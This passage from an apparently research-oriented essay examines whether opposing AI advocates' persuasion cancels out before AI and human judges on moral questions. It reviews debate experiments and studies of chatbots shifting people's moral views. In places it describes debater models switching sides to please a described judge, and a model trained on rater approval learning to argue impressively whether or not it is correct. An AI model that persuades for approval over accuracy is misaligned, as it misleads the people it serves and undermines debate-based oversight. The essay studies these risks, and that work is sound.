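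But the judge may have shared the debaters' views. The debaters seem to have often agreed with each other. For example, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. Suppose the judge agreed with a debater on 80% of the questions and never changed its mind. The debater would win 80% of the time when arguing for its own view and 20% when arguing against it, even if believing a view didn't make the debater more persuasive. A better test would compare two equally skilled models arguing for the same answer to the same question, when only one of them had favoured that answer beforehand.

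The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that each debater had written for and against its own view, without telling GPT-5-chat which were which. It rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. A model might also need more evidence for a side that is harder to defend.

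The debaters lost more often with the arguments that GPT-5-chat preferred. A judge who summed the quality of each side's arguments could produce this result only if its starting view or the merits outweighed the difference in quality. The two findings also come from different models and tasks, since GPT-5-chat compared single arguments and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whole debates.

### The second speaker and the leftover side

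In the sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. If a coin flip decided each debate, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing, and rarely more than 162.

The chance to reply last probably explains part of this, but the way sides were assigned may also have contributed. Before each sequential debate, the first speaker chose a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own view. One description was of a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, which they rarely did without a description. When they switched, the second speaker got the side that matched the model's own view.

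The real judge had no such personality and was only instructed to be objective. The first speaker may therefore have picked a side that neither it nor the judge favoured, and left the easier side to its opponent. Carro and colleagues had each model in a pairing speak first once to balance the sides, but this doesn't work if both models choose the same side when they go first. The simultaneous debates avoid this problem.

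The switching also shows how rewarding advocates for winning can affect what a judge hears. If a committee let two AI advocates choose their sides, both might choose the side they expected the committee to like.

### A judge who keeps choosing the same side

On average, the judge chose its most common answer to a question in 77.7% of consultancy sessions, 85.9% of sequential debates and 84.5% of simultaneous ones. A judge who tossed a coin would score about 64% with 8 verdicts per question, 61% with 12 and 58% with 24. These scores are above 50% because one answer usually comes up more often by luck. The real judge was far more consistent, although the debaters and their wording kept changing.

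The lower figure for consultancy fits the idea that opponents offset each other. Half the consultants argued against the judge's usual answer. If all the unusual verdicts came from those sessions, the judge rejected its usual answer in up to 45% of them. In simultaneous debates, where one debater always defended that answer, the judge rejected it only 15.5% of the time.

Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs contributed substantially to this consistency. That is plausible, but at least three explanations fit the same figure. The table expresses them in log-odds, treating the judge's 84.5% as a degree of belief.

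| Explanation | Starting view | Merits | Net push | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge already favoured one side | +1.7 | 0 | 0 | +1.7 (85%) |
| One side had better reasons | 0 | +1.7 | 0 | +1.7 (85%) |
| One side had more moving material | 0 | 0 | +1.7 | +1.7 (85%) |

The advocates' effects on the judge cancel out in the first two rows but not in the third. The judge learns something from the merits only in the second row.

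The experiments lack a control in which the judge answers each question many times before hearing any arguments. If the judge chooses one answer 85% of the time both before and after the debates, the arguments have made no net difference, but if it moves from 50% to 85%, something in the debates moved it. Each question needs its own comparison, because shifts in opposite directions on different questions could leave the average unchanged.

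This control would separate the first row from the other two, but it can't distinguish better reasons from more moving material. To distinguish those, researchers could fix the list of reasons for each side and have two equally weak debaters present them, then two equally strong ones. The merits would stay the same, while any advantage in persuasive material would grow with the debaters' skill. If the judge's preference for one side also grew, part of it would probably be due to push.

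### Models with and without arguments

*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine language models on contentious issues in American society, first without arguments, as a baseline, and then with arguments written by people. Some prompts gave arguments for only one side, some gave three for one side and one for the other, and some gave equal numbers for both. Five models answered questions on 107 issues, and the other four on the ten most disputed.

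In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it had read anything. A researcher who saw only the model's answers after a balanced debate could easily conclude that the debate had produced a preference the model already had.

The nine models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Its answers could change a lot depending on the arguments it read. Asked whether to take down historic statues, it split evenly when given no arguments. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time, but with one for and three against, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time.

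Equal numbers of arguments might therefore not cancel here. If their effects add in log-odds, the two mixed results imply that each argument for removal shifted the log-odds by about 1.0 towards removal, and each argument against shifted them by about 0.5 the other way. One of each would leave the model favouring removal 64% of the time. But additivity is doubtful. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced this to 6.7% of the time.

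Balanced arguments can also lead a judge to give a verdict when it would otherwise have abstained. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time when it was given no arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov found that such refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers for each side.

Models seem to hold their starting views more firmly on some questions than on others. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could change each other's decisions on morally ambiguous scenarios but had little success on clear-cut ones. Carro and colleagues used both kinds and dropped every question on which a debater wavered, which may have left a larger share of questions on which the judge was already sure.

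### Limits of the AI experiment

People might judge the same debates differently than AI judges do. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared AI and human ratings of more than 600 debate speeches. The strongest AI judges often ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. Lower scores matter little when choosing between two sides, since marking both down equally doesn't change the winner. The judge's starting view matters more, because a language model's opinion about whether to keep a promise may be a poor guide to a committee member's opinion, or to how strongly they hold it.

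The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge was also small. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that outscored the judge on general benchmarks but gave them no private information, and they acknowledge that such debaters may be a weak stand-in for a superhuman advocate. A much better persuader might sway a judge that o3 did not.

Finally, the questions had no answer key, so the experiment measured which side won and how consistently, but not whether the judge was right. An 85% preference for driving the brother home could reflect good moral judgement or a habit the judge picked up in training.

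### One AI persuader and human moral views

No published study appears to have put two opposing AI advocates, superhuman or ordinary, before human judges on a moral question. The human judges in the later study by Carro and colleagues heard debates only on factual topics. Most of the evidence on people's moral views comes from experiments with a single chatbot.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then discussed four of the acts with each person, arguing for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. A different chatbot discussed another four acts without raising their morality. Twenty-six people heard arguments in both directions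 and came back two weeks later.

| Chatbot's aim | Rating before | Rating just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| No persuasion | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The same chatbot moved the same people about three times as far towards strictness as towards leniency. Equal skill clearly didn't produce equal effects, but the cases were different, so this doesn't show that strictness is easier to argue for in general. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people give them again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so drift could explain some of the movement. The ratings in the third row started near the middle and could hardly show such drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

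*Tailored Truths* (2025) also found that a language model was more persuasive when it argued for a proposal than against one. On topics such as lab-grown meat and the genetic engineering of babies, it moved people by an average of 0.96 points on a rating scale when arguing for a proposal and 0.63 when arguing against.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means causing one person's death. More than 30% reversed their judgment after reading a language model's counterarguments. The study did not compare these with counterarguments from a person, so the arguments may have mattered more than the fact that an AI wrote them.

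Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to testing opposite sides. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences for overall well-being. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with only one of the chatbots, so nobody heard both sides. The researchers measured attachment to rules and concern for consequences separately, a week before the conversations, during them and two weeks later.

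The chatbot that argued from rules increased people's attachment to rules but left their concern for consequences unchanged, and the other chatbot did the reverse. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The chatbots were about equally effective, but they changed separate attitudes rather than pushing one attitude in opposite directions. If the effects add, a judge who heard both chatbots would become more attached to rules and more concerned about consequences, even if the chatbots pulled a particular verdict in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues did not test the effect of hearing both.

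### People who hear both sides

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 83 people discussed with chatbots whether economic growth can help protect the environment, which is partly a factual question. One chatbot always disagreed with the user, one always agreed, and one offered an argument for each side. After talking to the chatbot that disagreed, 59% of users had changed their position, compared with 31% after talking to the one that gave both sides.

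This roughly fits cancellation, because adding the other side's arguments removed much of the effect. But 33% also changed position after talking to the chatbot that agreed with them. Some of them probably had second thoughts that had little to do with its arguments, and moving from a definite answer to "not sure" counted as a change. There was no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how many of the 31% would have changed anyway.

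Moral judgements can change without an obvious cause. Rehren (2020) compared people's answers to moral questions over time and found changes that were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons. A four-group test on a moral question therefore needs the group that hears neither advocate.

Older experiments gave people lists of reasons with no advocate. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Most people in all three groups kept their original choice. Their first decision predicted their final one far better than the reasons they had read did. People who saw only opposing reasons changed more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small.

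If opposing reasons alone barely move people, the supporting reasons have little to cancel. Most people in the group that saw both sides would then keep their original choice whether or not the two sets of reasons cancelled out.

*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 3,001 Americans and five public issues, including animal testing and drone strikes, with eight reasons for each side. Again, most people kept their position. They rated reasons for their own side as more compelling, even after the researchers controlled for participants' prior knowledge and whether a reason was new to them. Many of those who saw all 16 reasons and kept their position became more confident in it, so balanced reasons can make people harder to persuade later even when they don't change their positions.

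Longer exposure to opposing arguments had more effect. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 students through a semester of moral philosophy. The course presented arguments for and against practices such as eating meat. On 12 controversies, the students' views moved 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale than those of 62 students who did not take the course. The students weren't randomly assigned, though the researchers found no systematic differences between the groups at the start.

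Changing one's mind was associated with relying less on intuition. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence, but not with changing one's mind. Oktar and colleagues suggest that hearing both sides gives people with strong intuitions a reason to doubt them. On this account, hearing opposing arguments together can weaken a person's starting view, instead of the arguments cancelling out and leaving it intact.

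### Moral conviction

Psychologists call an attitude a moral conviction when a person experiences it as a matter of fundamental right and wrong rather than taste or custom. Two people can oppose animal farming equally strongly on a rating scale, one out of moral conviction and the other because they dislike the smell. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, compare the certainty of someone with a moral conviction to the certainty that 2 + 2 = 4. In their three studies, attitudes were more likely to be moral convictions when people saw them as expressing who they were as individuals.

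In an experiment on resistance to social pressure, students gave their views on torturing suspected terrorists, and at least a day later joined an online discussion in which everyone else appeared to hold the opposite view. Students with stronger moral convictions about torture were less likely to go along with the majority, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength. But the pressure came from unanimous fellow students, so a skilled advocate with new arguments might be more persuasive.

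This resistance has limits. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* cites an experiment in which people followed the majority on moral dilemmas, although it also reports that such pressure affects moral norms less than other norms. *People on opposite sides* (Young, 2021) reports research in which messages covering both sides made people with morally based attitudes more willing to consider opposing views, though not necessarily to accept them.

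Evidence is mixed on whether people with strong views are harder for AI to persuade. In *Tailored Truths*, the strength of people's initial opinions did not significantly predict how far the AI moved them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from political values. The conversations suggested that moderates were easier to persuade and that people with extreme views sometimes held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. But a strong opinion isn't necessarily a moral conviction, and neither result settles how much moral conviction protects someone from an AI advocate.

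An experiment with two AI advocates would need to measure each person's moral conviction and starting view before the hearing. Suppose a committee member with a strong moral conviction has 27% confidence in a phase-out both before and after hearing the two sides. The advocates' effects might have cancelled out, or neither advocate might have moved the member. To tell which happened, the experiment would need to compare the member with similar people who heard only one advocate.

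## Which of the four assumptions hold for moral questions

Suppose the two advocates' effects cancel, so the committee member's judgment depends only on their starting view and the merits. On a factual question, enough evidence can outweigh the starting view. If the question is whether most caged hens break a bone before slaughter, each new set of inspection records adds evidence. Ten sets worth +0.5 each would take a member who started at 27% to 98%, and one who started at 73% to more than 99%. Further inspections can then show whether they were right.

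Evidence of this kind does not settle whether keeping hens in cages is wrong. Charles Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) restates the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that, whatever a scientist could find out about a thing, people can still sensibly ask whether it is good. A member who has read every inspection record can still ask whether cheap eggs justify the hens' broken bones. On questions with no answer key, like those Carro and colleagues used, the member's judgment then depends on how the case strikes them and on whatever the moral reasons contribute.

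The cancellation equation lists the starting view and the merits separately, but a moral intuition can belong to both. If Advocate A asks whether the member would keep a dog in a cage that size, A is turning an attitude the member already had into a reason. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) names wide reflective equilibrium as the most common method in modern moral philosophy. People who use it adjust their judgements about cases, their principles and their background beliefs until these support one another. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives an example from John Rawls. The principle that the majority's will is just may seem plausible at first, but it conflicts with the judgement that everyone has an inviolable right to freedom of conscience, so Rawls revises the principle. A judge who reasons this way treats some intuitions as evidence and gives up others, rather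 than simply adding the merits to a fixed starting number.

### What the verdict is worth to a realist, a constructivist and an anti-realist

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. For a realist, cancellation removes one source of error, and the verdict then depends on the member's intuitions and grasp of the reasons. Those intuitions may be badly wrong. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about ethics, argues that if realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird. A member might start with log-odds of −3 (5%) on a true moral claim, hear merits that add 2, and end at 27%. They would have learned a great deal but still reached the wrong verdict.

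A more hopeful realist might expect AI advocates to know the moral truth better than the judge does. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI researcher known as Davidad argues that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. The other participant replies that neither people nor models have found any such concept, that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt, and that people who reason about things they can't check go wrong within a few steps. Davidad had been less sure for some years, became confident again after talking to language models about it, and concedes that this ought to make some people very suspicious. An outsider can't easily tell whether the models gave good reasons or were just persuasive.

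Other philosophers define the right answer by reflection. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street as looking for the most fundamental principles in the internal logic of moral claims. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), examines a related view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. For example, someone about to spend $10,000 on a piano might prefer to give the money to a malaria charity if they vividly imagined the lives it would save. On this view, the merits are whatever would move the member under ideal reflection, and the push is whatever moves them only because their reflection is not ideal.

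It is hard to say which way of reflecting is ideal. Carlsmith doubts that full information is enough, because someone who knows everything may still have to choose between two things they value. The person's own preferred way of reflecting may not settle it either, since people can be torn about that too. And asking how an idealised self would choose to reflect is circular. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and can't leave this entirely to a hypothetical self. If so, hearing both sides without any push from the persuaders may still not determine the answer to a moral question.

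Stevenson's anti-realism makes the claim stranger. He held that moral judgements are mainly a way of influencing people. When someone tells a man that he ought not to steal, they are trying to make him disapprove of stealing, and the consequences they point out are "simply a means of facilitating your influence". Stevenson compared the difference between his theory and older ones to that between irrigating a desert and describing it. Apart from corrections of fact, the equation then becomes

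final view = starting view + influence A − influence B

and two equal influences leave the member exactly where they started. Perfect cancellation would make the moral part of the hearing pointless.

Someone who relies on cancellation wants the merits to guide the judge, and Stevenson foresaw a similar demand. *That Simple, Indefinable, Nonnatural Property Good* (1982) quotes a passage in which he imagines readers protesting that they want only truth to guide them. He answers, "What is this truth to be about?"

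The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. A union and a company arguing over wages may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, which figures can settle. They may also disagree about whether wages should go up, and that dispute may continue after they agree on the figures. Stevenson concluded that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. Two advocates could still help a committee facing such a dispute by correcting each other's factual errors.

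Many philosophers think that Stevenson conceded too much. According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare set out a rival theory in 1952 to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he thought Stevenson encouraged. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) quotes Michael Smith, who goes further and holds that moral argument makes sense only if moral judgements can be true or false. An anti-realist can reply that people still have standards for how they want others to influence them, and that lying violates those standards while pointing out an inconsistency does not. Such standards are enough to separate push from merits, but people with different standards will draw the line in different places.

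### Where the push ends and the merits begin

*After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025), a reader's notes on Alasdair MacIntyre's book, records his charge that emotivism, which includes Stevenson's theory, erases the distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. Views that define value by reflection have a milder form of the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but would regard it as an insight afterward.

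He considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, since an orator who can convince people of anything is a dubious influence. Debates in which two copies of a model swap sides are roughly this kind of test, because an advocate's success doesn't depend on which side is right if the advocate can succeed equally well on either side. But the novel would pass the test, because it works through its content, and the test would count against people's love of their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there.

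Whether the same hearing counts as a success can depend on where the line between merits and push is drawn. Suppose slaughterhouse footage moves an undecided member by +1 and a farmer's life story moves them by −1, leaving them at 50%. If both effects are push, they cancel exactly. But someone who thinks vivid acquaintance with the facts is part of good reflection might count 0.6 of the footage's effect as merits, and only 0.2 of the story's, because the member already knew how farmers live. The merits then total +0.4, which would have put the member at 60%, but a remaining push of −0.4 brought them back to 50%.

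### Two balanced hearings that end in different places

A process is path-dependent when its result depends on the order of its steps. A hearing can be path-dependent if one argument changes the standards the judge uses to weigh later arguments.

Suppose a committee member judges farming by two standards, the suffering it causes and what people owe their own community, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Advocate A starts by arguing that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, and advocate B by arguing that obligations begin at home. Whichever argument the member hears first shifts the weights by 0.3 in its favor. Then A makes an argument about hens, and B makes one about farming families. Each of these arguments is worth twice the weight of the standard it appeals to.

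If A speaks first, the weight on suffering rises to 0.8 and the weight on community falls to 0.2. B's argument about standards then shifts the weights by only 0.12, because it appeals to community, which now has two fifths of its former weight.

| | A speaks first | B speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on suffering after the first argument about standards | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weight on suffering after the second | 0.68 | 0.32 |
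| A's argument about hens | +1.36 | +0.64 |
| B's argument about families | −0.64 | −1.36 |
| Final view | +0.72 (67%) | −0.72 (33%) |

Both hearings contain the same four arguments from equally strong advocates. If the arguments about farming were ten times as strong, the two results would be 99.9% and 0.1%.

A member can correct some order effects, such as forgetting the first speaker, by rereading the transcript. In this example, rereading makes the order effect worse. By the same rule, a second reading in the original order would raise the weight on suffering to its maximum of 1, and B's arguments would then have no force. Forethought describes an extreme version, in which merely considering certain ideas makes people very likely to adopt them and hard to argue out of them. An equally skilled opponent doesn't help if the judge hears such an idea first.

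*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) shows formally how much the ranking of standards can matter. It analyses seven arguments in a dilemma about a collision with a drunk driver. A reasoner who puts duties above consequences accepts four of the arguments, and one who puts consequences first accepts three. Both accept the same two arguments and reject another two, so the ranking affects only the other three.

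How far real people's values depend on their history is partly an empirical question, as *How path dependent are human values* points out. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics, moves house with her, reads Seneca and ends up with different values. Superhuman advocates might strengthen such effects by taking people further in moral reflection than they would go unaided. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

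Some moral conclusions may hold whatever order the arguments are heard in. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Suppose the committee in the example also considers a ban on cages, which has an extra 1.5 in its favour on either standard. The ban ends at 90% if A speaks first and 69% if B does. If the committee ran the hearing in both orders, before different members, it could act on the ban with some confidence. For the phase-out, the two results average 50%, which reflects a disagreement about standards, and a realist would add that one of the two members may be right.

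### Advocates for those who cannot speak

Equal capability might be easier to get on a moral question than on a factual one. The election chatbots differed in accuracy because the same models had worse material for one candidate. An argument about principle relies on fewer facts that a model could get wrong. Most old moral disputes have had able defenders on both sides, and a large model has probably read them. If intuitions are evidence, a position that appeals to more people may deserve some of its persuasive advantage.

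Self-interest gives some positions an advantage they don't deserve. A committee member who eats meat has a reason to hope that B is right. Forethought suggests that people may prefer not to learn moral facts that would motivate them to act against their own interests, which could be why they dislike lectures about giving to charity. If B persuades this member, they can keep eating meat with a clear conscience, and A can't offer them that however well it argues.

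Positions also differ in whether those they affect can speak for themselves. Forethought observes that societies reduced discrimination against and cruelty toward groups of people because those groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. People who don't yet exist can't complain that nobody created them, and designers could build digital minds that never object to servitude. At the hearing, a farmer can describe losing a farm and answer questions. A can cite studies of hens or write a speech in a hen's voice, but the member will know that A made it up.

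On moral questions, designers can make the advocates roughly equal, but often not the positions they defend. The positions should be nearly equal when two siblings dispute who cares for a parent, because both can testify and both have something to lose. They are probably least equal when a question affects animals or future generations, who cannot testify.

### Arguments that force a choice

Additivity is plausible when people agree on what matters and disagree about amounts, as they might when weighing climate damage against lost livelihoods.

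Many moral arguments instead show people that their beliefs conflict. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man holds three beliefs that can't all be true: that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally.

A might make a similar argument about pigs. Suppose two committee members hold the three beliefs in the table with different degrees of confidence and have never noticed that they can't all be true. If the beliefs were independent beforehand, ruling out the case where all three are true changes the members' confidence as follows.

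| Belief | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to keep a dog in a crate for life | 90% → 80% | 60% → 18% |
| It is permissible to keep a sow in one | 80% → 60% | 95% → 90% |
| Dogs and pigs don't differ in any way that matters here | 70% → 40% | 90% → 79% |

The first member becomes much less sure that sow crates are permissible. The second mostly concludes that crating a dog would be permissible too. A wanted to help pigs, but mainly weakened the case for protecting dogs in the second member's mind. No fixed number could represent the strength of this argument, because its effect depends on which belief each listener is most willing to give up.

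Reframing can also remove an argument without outweighing it. Most people don't count a burglar's lost income as a reason against enforcing the law. If A persuades the member that farming animals is a wrong like burglary, B's figures on farm incomes lose most of their force, even though A hasn't disputed them. B can weaken A's arguments in the same way by persuading the member that the question is whether the state may decide what people eat.

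Additivity therefore looks like a fair approximation for moral questions of degree, but a poor one for questions about what counts morally. Debates over animal farming involve both, and a skilled advocate would presumably steer the debate towards whichever kind suits its side.

### More than two answers

If the committee must answer yes or no, designers can make the advocates' rewards zero-sum as easily on a moral question as on any other. Moral disputes may even help, since each advocate has a motive to attack the other's moral standards as well as its factual claims.

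But many moral questions have more than two answers. Suppose the member gives a one-third chance each to a phase-out, welfare reform and no change. A argues for a phase-out and B for no change, and each multiplies the odds of its own option relative to reform by the same factor. Reform's chance falls to 16% with pushes of size 1, about 2% with pushes of size 3, and about one in a billion with pushes of size 20. The phase-out and no change remain equally likely, so the pushes cancel out between those two options, but together they almost eliminate reform, even though neither advocate argued against it.

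The opposite happens if the advocates spend the hearing attacking each other's options. If each push of size 1 lowers the odds of the opponent's option instead of raising the odds of the advocate's own, reform rises from 33% to 58%, again without any change in its merits. As in the earlier example of the committee's growing reliance on AI advocates, pushes that offset each other on one scale can add up on another.

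A third advocate would restore the balance here, because three equal pushes for three options also cancel. But the committee would still have to turn three comparisons into one verdict. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes a company that can launch one of two products and, by its analysis, should launch the first. A third product then becomes available that beats the first but loses to the second. Each product now loses to another, and under the same rules the company should launch nothing. A committee that preferred reform to a phase-out, a phase-out to no change, and no change to reform would be in the same position. If it heard the options two at a time, the one that entered last would win.

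The assumption of zero-sum incentives is the easiest of the four to meet for a single yes-or-no proposal. But on an open question, such as how people should treat farm animals, a moral view that few people hold may never get an advocate.

### Convictions that a judge will not trade

Some people weigh moral reasons against each other. A member might think that a longer transition is worse for animals but better for farmers, and look for the point where the two balance. Adding up the reasons is a reasonable simplification of how such a person judges.

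Other people give some considerations absolute priority. Suppose a member asks first whether a policy violates anyone's rights, and considers welfare only if the options tie on rights. If the pushes on rights leave a residual of −0.01 and the options are otherwise tied on rights, the member decides against a phase-out even if the merits on welfare are worth +5. The usual reassurance that equal advocates need only cancel approximately doesn't apply to people who rank considerations this way.

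A different kind of judge holds a conviction that no argument will shift, for example that killing an animal for food is murder. Neither the persuaders nor the merits of the other side's case can move this judge. Such a judge isn't necessarily reasoning badly. Rawls treated freedom of conscience as inviolable and changed the principle that conflicted with it, and most people would think less of a judge who could be argued into supporting slavery. But a judge whose conviction is mistaken will feel just as sure of it.

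The assumption that the judge sums the arguments from both sides is probably the least realistic of the four for questions on which people hold moral convictions. Designers can choose the advocates and set the rewards, but a human judge already has a way of reasoning.

### Convincing advice that is wrong

An AI system that aims to benefit people could still reach a badly mistaken moral theory and argue for it so well that people adopt it. The mistake could become permanent if a society rebuilt its institutions around the theory before anyone noticed the error. This could happen even if the AI isn't deceptive. For example, a developer trying to make a model better at philosophy might train it on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments, and the model would learn to write arguments that philosophers find impressive, whether or not they are correct.

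An opposing advocate offers partial protection. Suppose the raters overvalued arguments from one simple principle, and both advocates learned to use them. Each such argument then gives a judge with similar tastes an extra push of 1. If both sides have a simple principle, the extra pushes cancel. But if A can say that nobody should cause suffering for pleasure, while B's case rests on a dozen modest considerations, only A gets the extra push. B can object that the principle is too simple, but B has to convince a judge who likes simple principles.

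One possible remedy is to penalise a model in training whenever it convinces its raters of something provably false, in the hope that it becomes worse at arguing for falsehoods in general. But ethics has far fewer provable falsehoods than mathematics, so the model might learn to be careful only where somebody can prove it wrong. Carlsmith raises a related doubt about applying to ethics standards of reasoning from subjects where people can check the answers. Simplicity may be a virtue in physics because the truth about physics is often simple, but that is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about value. A moral realist could answer that there is such a truth, though nobody has shown that it is simple.

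*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that, once AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, we hand most high-stakes decisions to ones that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. This would avoid locking in today's values, which is an advantage if those values are wrong. But a skilled advocate can also sway such an AI when it acts as a judge, and its standards could depend on which arguments it heard first.

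*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, is more pessimistic about human judges. It argues that when highly persuasive AI arguments are common, people lose much of their justification for beliefs they form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, where a person gets a reason to distrust the support for a belief but no reason to think the belief false. On a moral question, a member who no longer trusted the arguments would mostly fall back on their starting view, which may have come from earlier persuasion that was no better.

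### Deliberative polls as a neutral standard

Without an answer key, researchers could still compare AI influence with a process people already accept as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls for this comparison, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. People who disagree about where opinion ought to move might still agree that deliberative polls are a legitimate way to move it.

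Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting rules and chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed one of the subjects with the model, typically for about ten minutes, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Nobody had told the models to persuade, but 44% of the people who discussed a policy subject said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in these conversations too, while the control group showed no such pattern.

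The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the deliberative polls but did not detectably change after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. An opposing advocate might counteract that, but each conversation in the experiment had only one AI.

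The six models came from different companies and had very similar effects on people's views, although people rated the conversations quite differently. This suggests that two rival models might have fairly equal influence, which would help them cancel out. But it also suggests that they may share whatever slant they have, in which case using models from different companies would not remove it.

A committee could use the benchmark by holding two-sided AI hearings on questions that already have deliberative polls. If opinion moved the same way as in the polls, the committee would have some reason to trust the same advocates on questions without a poll. It would need to compare the size of the shifts as well as their pattern, because the correlation can be perfect even if the advocates move everyone ten times as far as deliberation did. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against using the benchmark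 as a training target, and note that an AI's results might sometimes differ from the polls because it gave people better information.

Whether the standard is neutral depends partly on one's view of ethics. To a realist, a deliberative poll is one more fallible instrument, and its random sample of citizens includes farmers and people who eat meat but leaves out animals such as hens, whose interests may also matter. Someone who defines the right answer by idealised reflection may find the poll more attractive because it roughly approximates that reflection. Stevenson rejected the idea that "good" means what most people would approve of if they knew all about it, calling it "democratic propaganda in the guise of a definition". Hewitt and colleagues make the weaker claim that influence in line with a legitimate process is more desirable at first sight. They acknowledge that the process has its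 roots in Western liberal democracy and that someone has to choose the briefing materials.

The proposals they tested were also policy questions, many of which depend heavily on facts about costs and consequences. Agreement with a poll on hydrogen fuel or ranked-choice voting is weak evidence about how the same models would influence people's views on the moral status of a pig. Researchers would first need deliberative polls on moral questions, with time for participants to argue about standards as well as facts.
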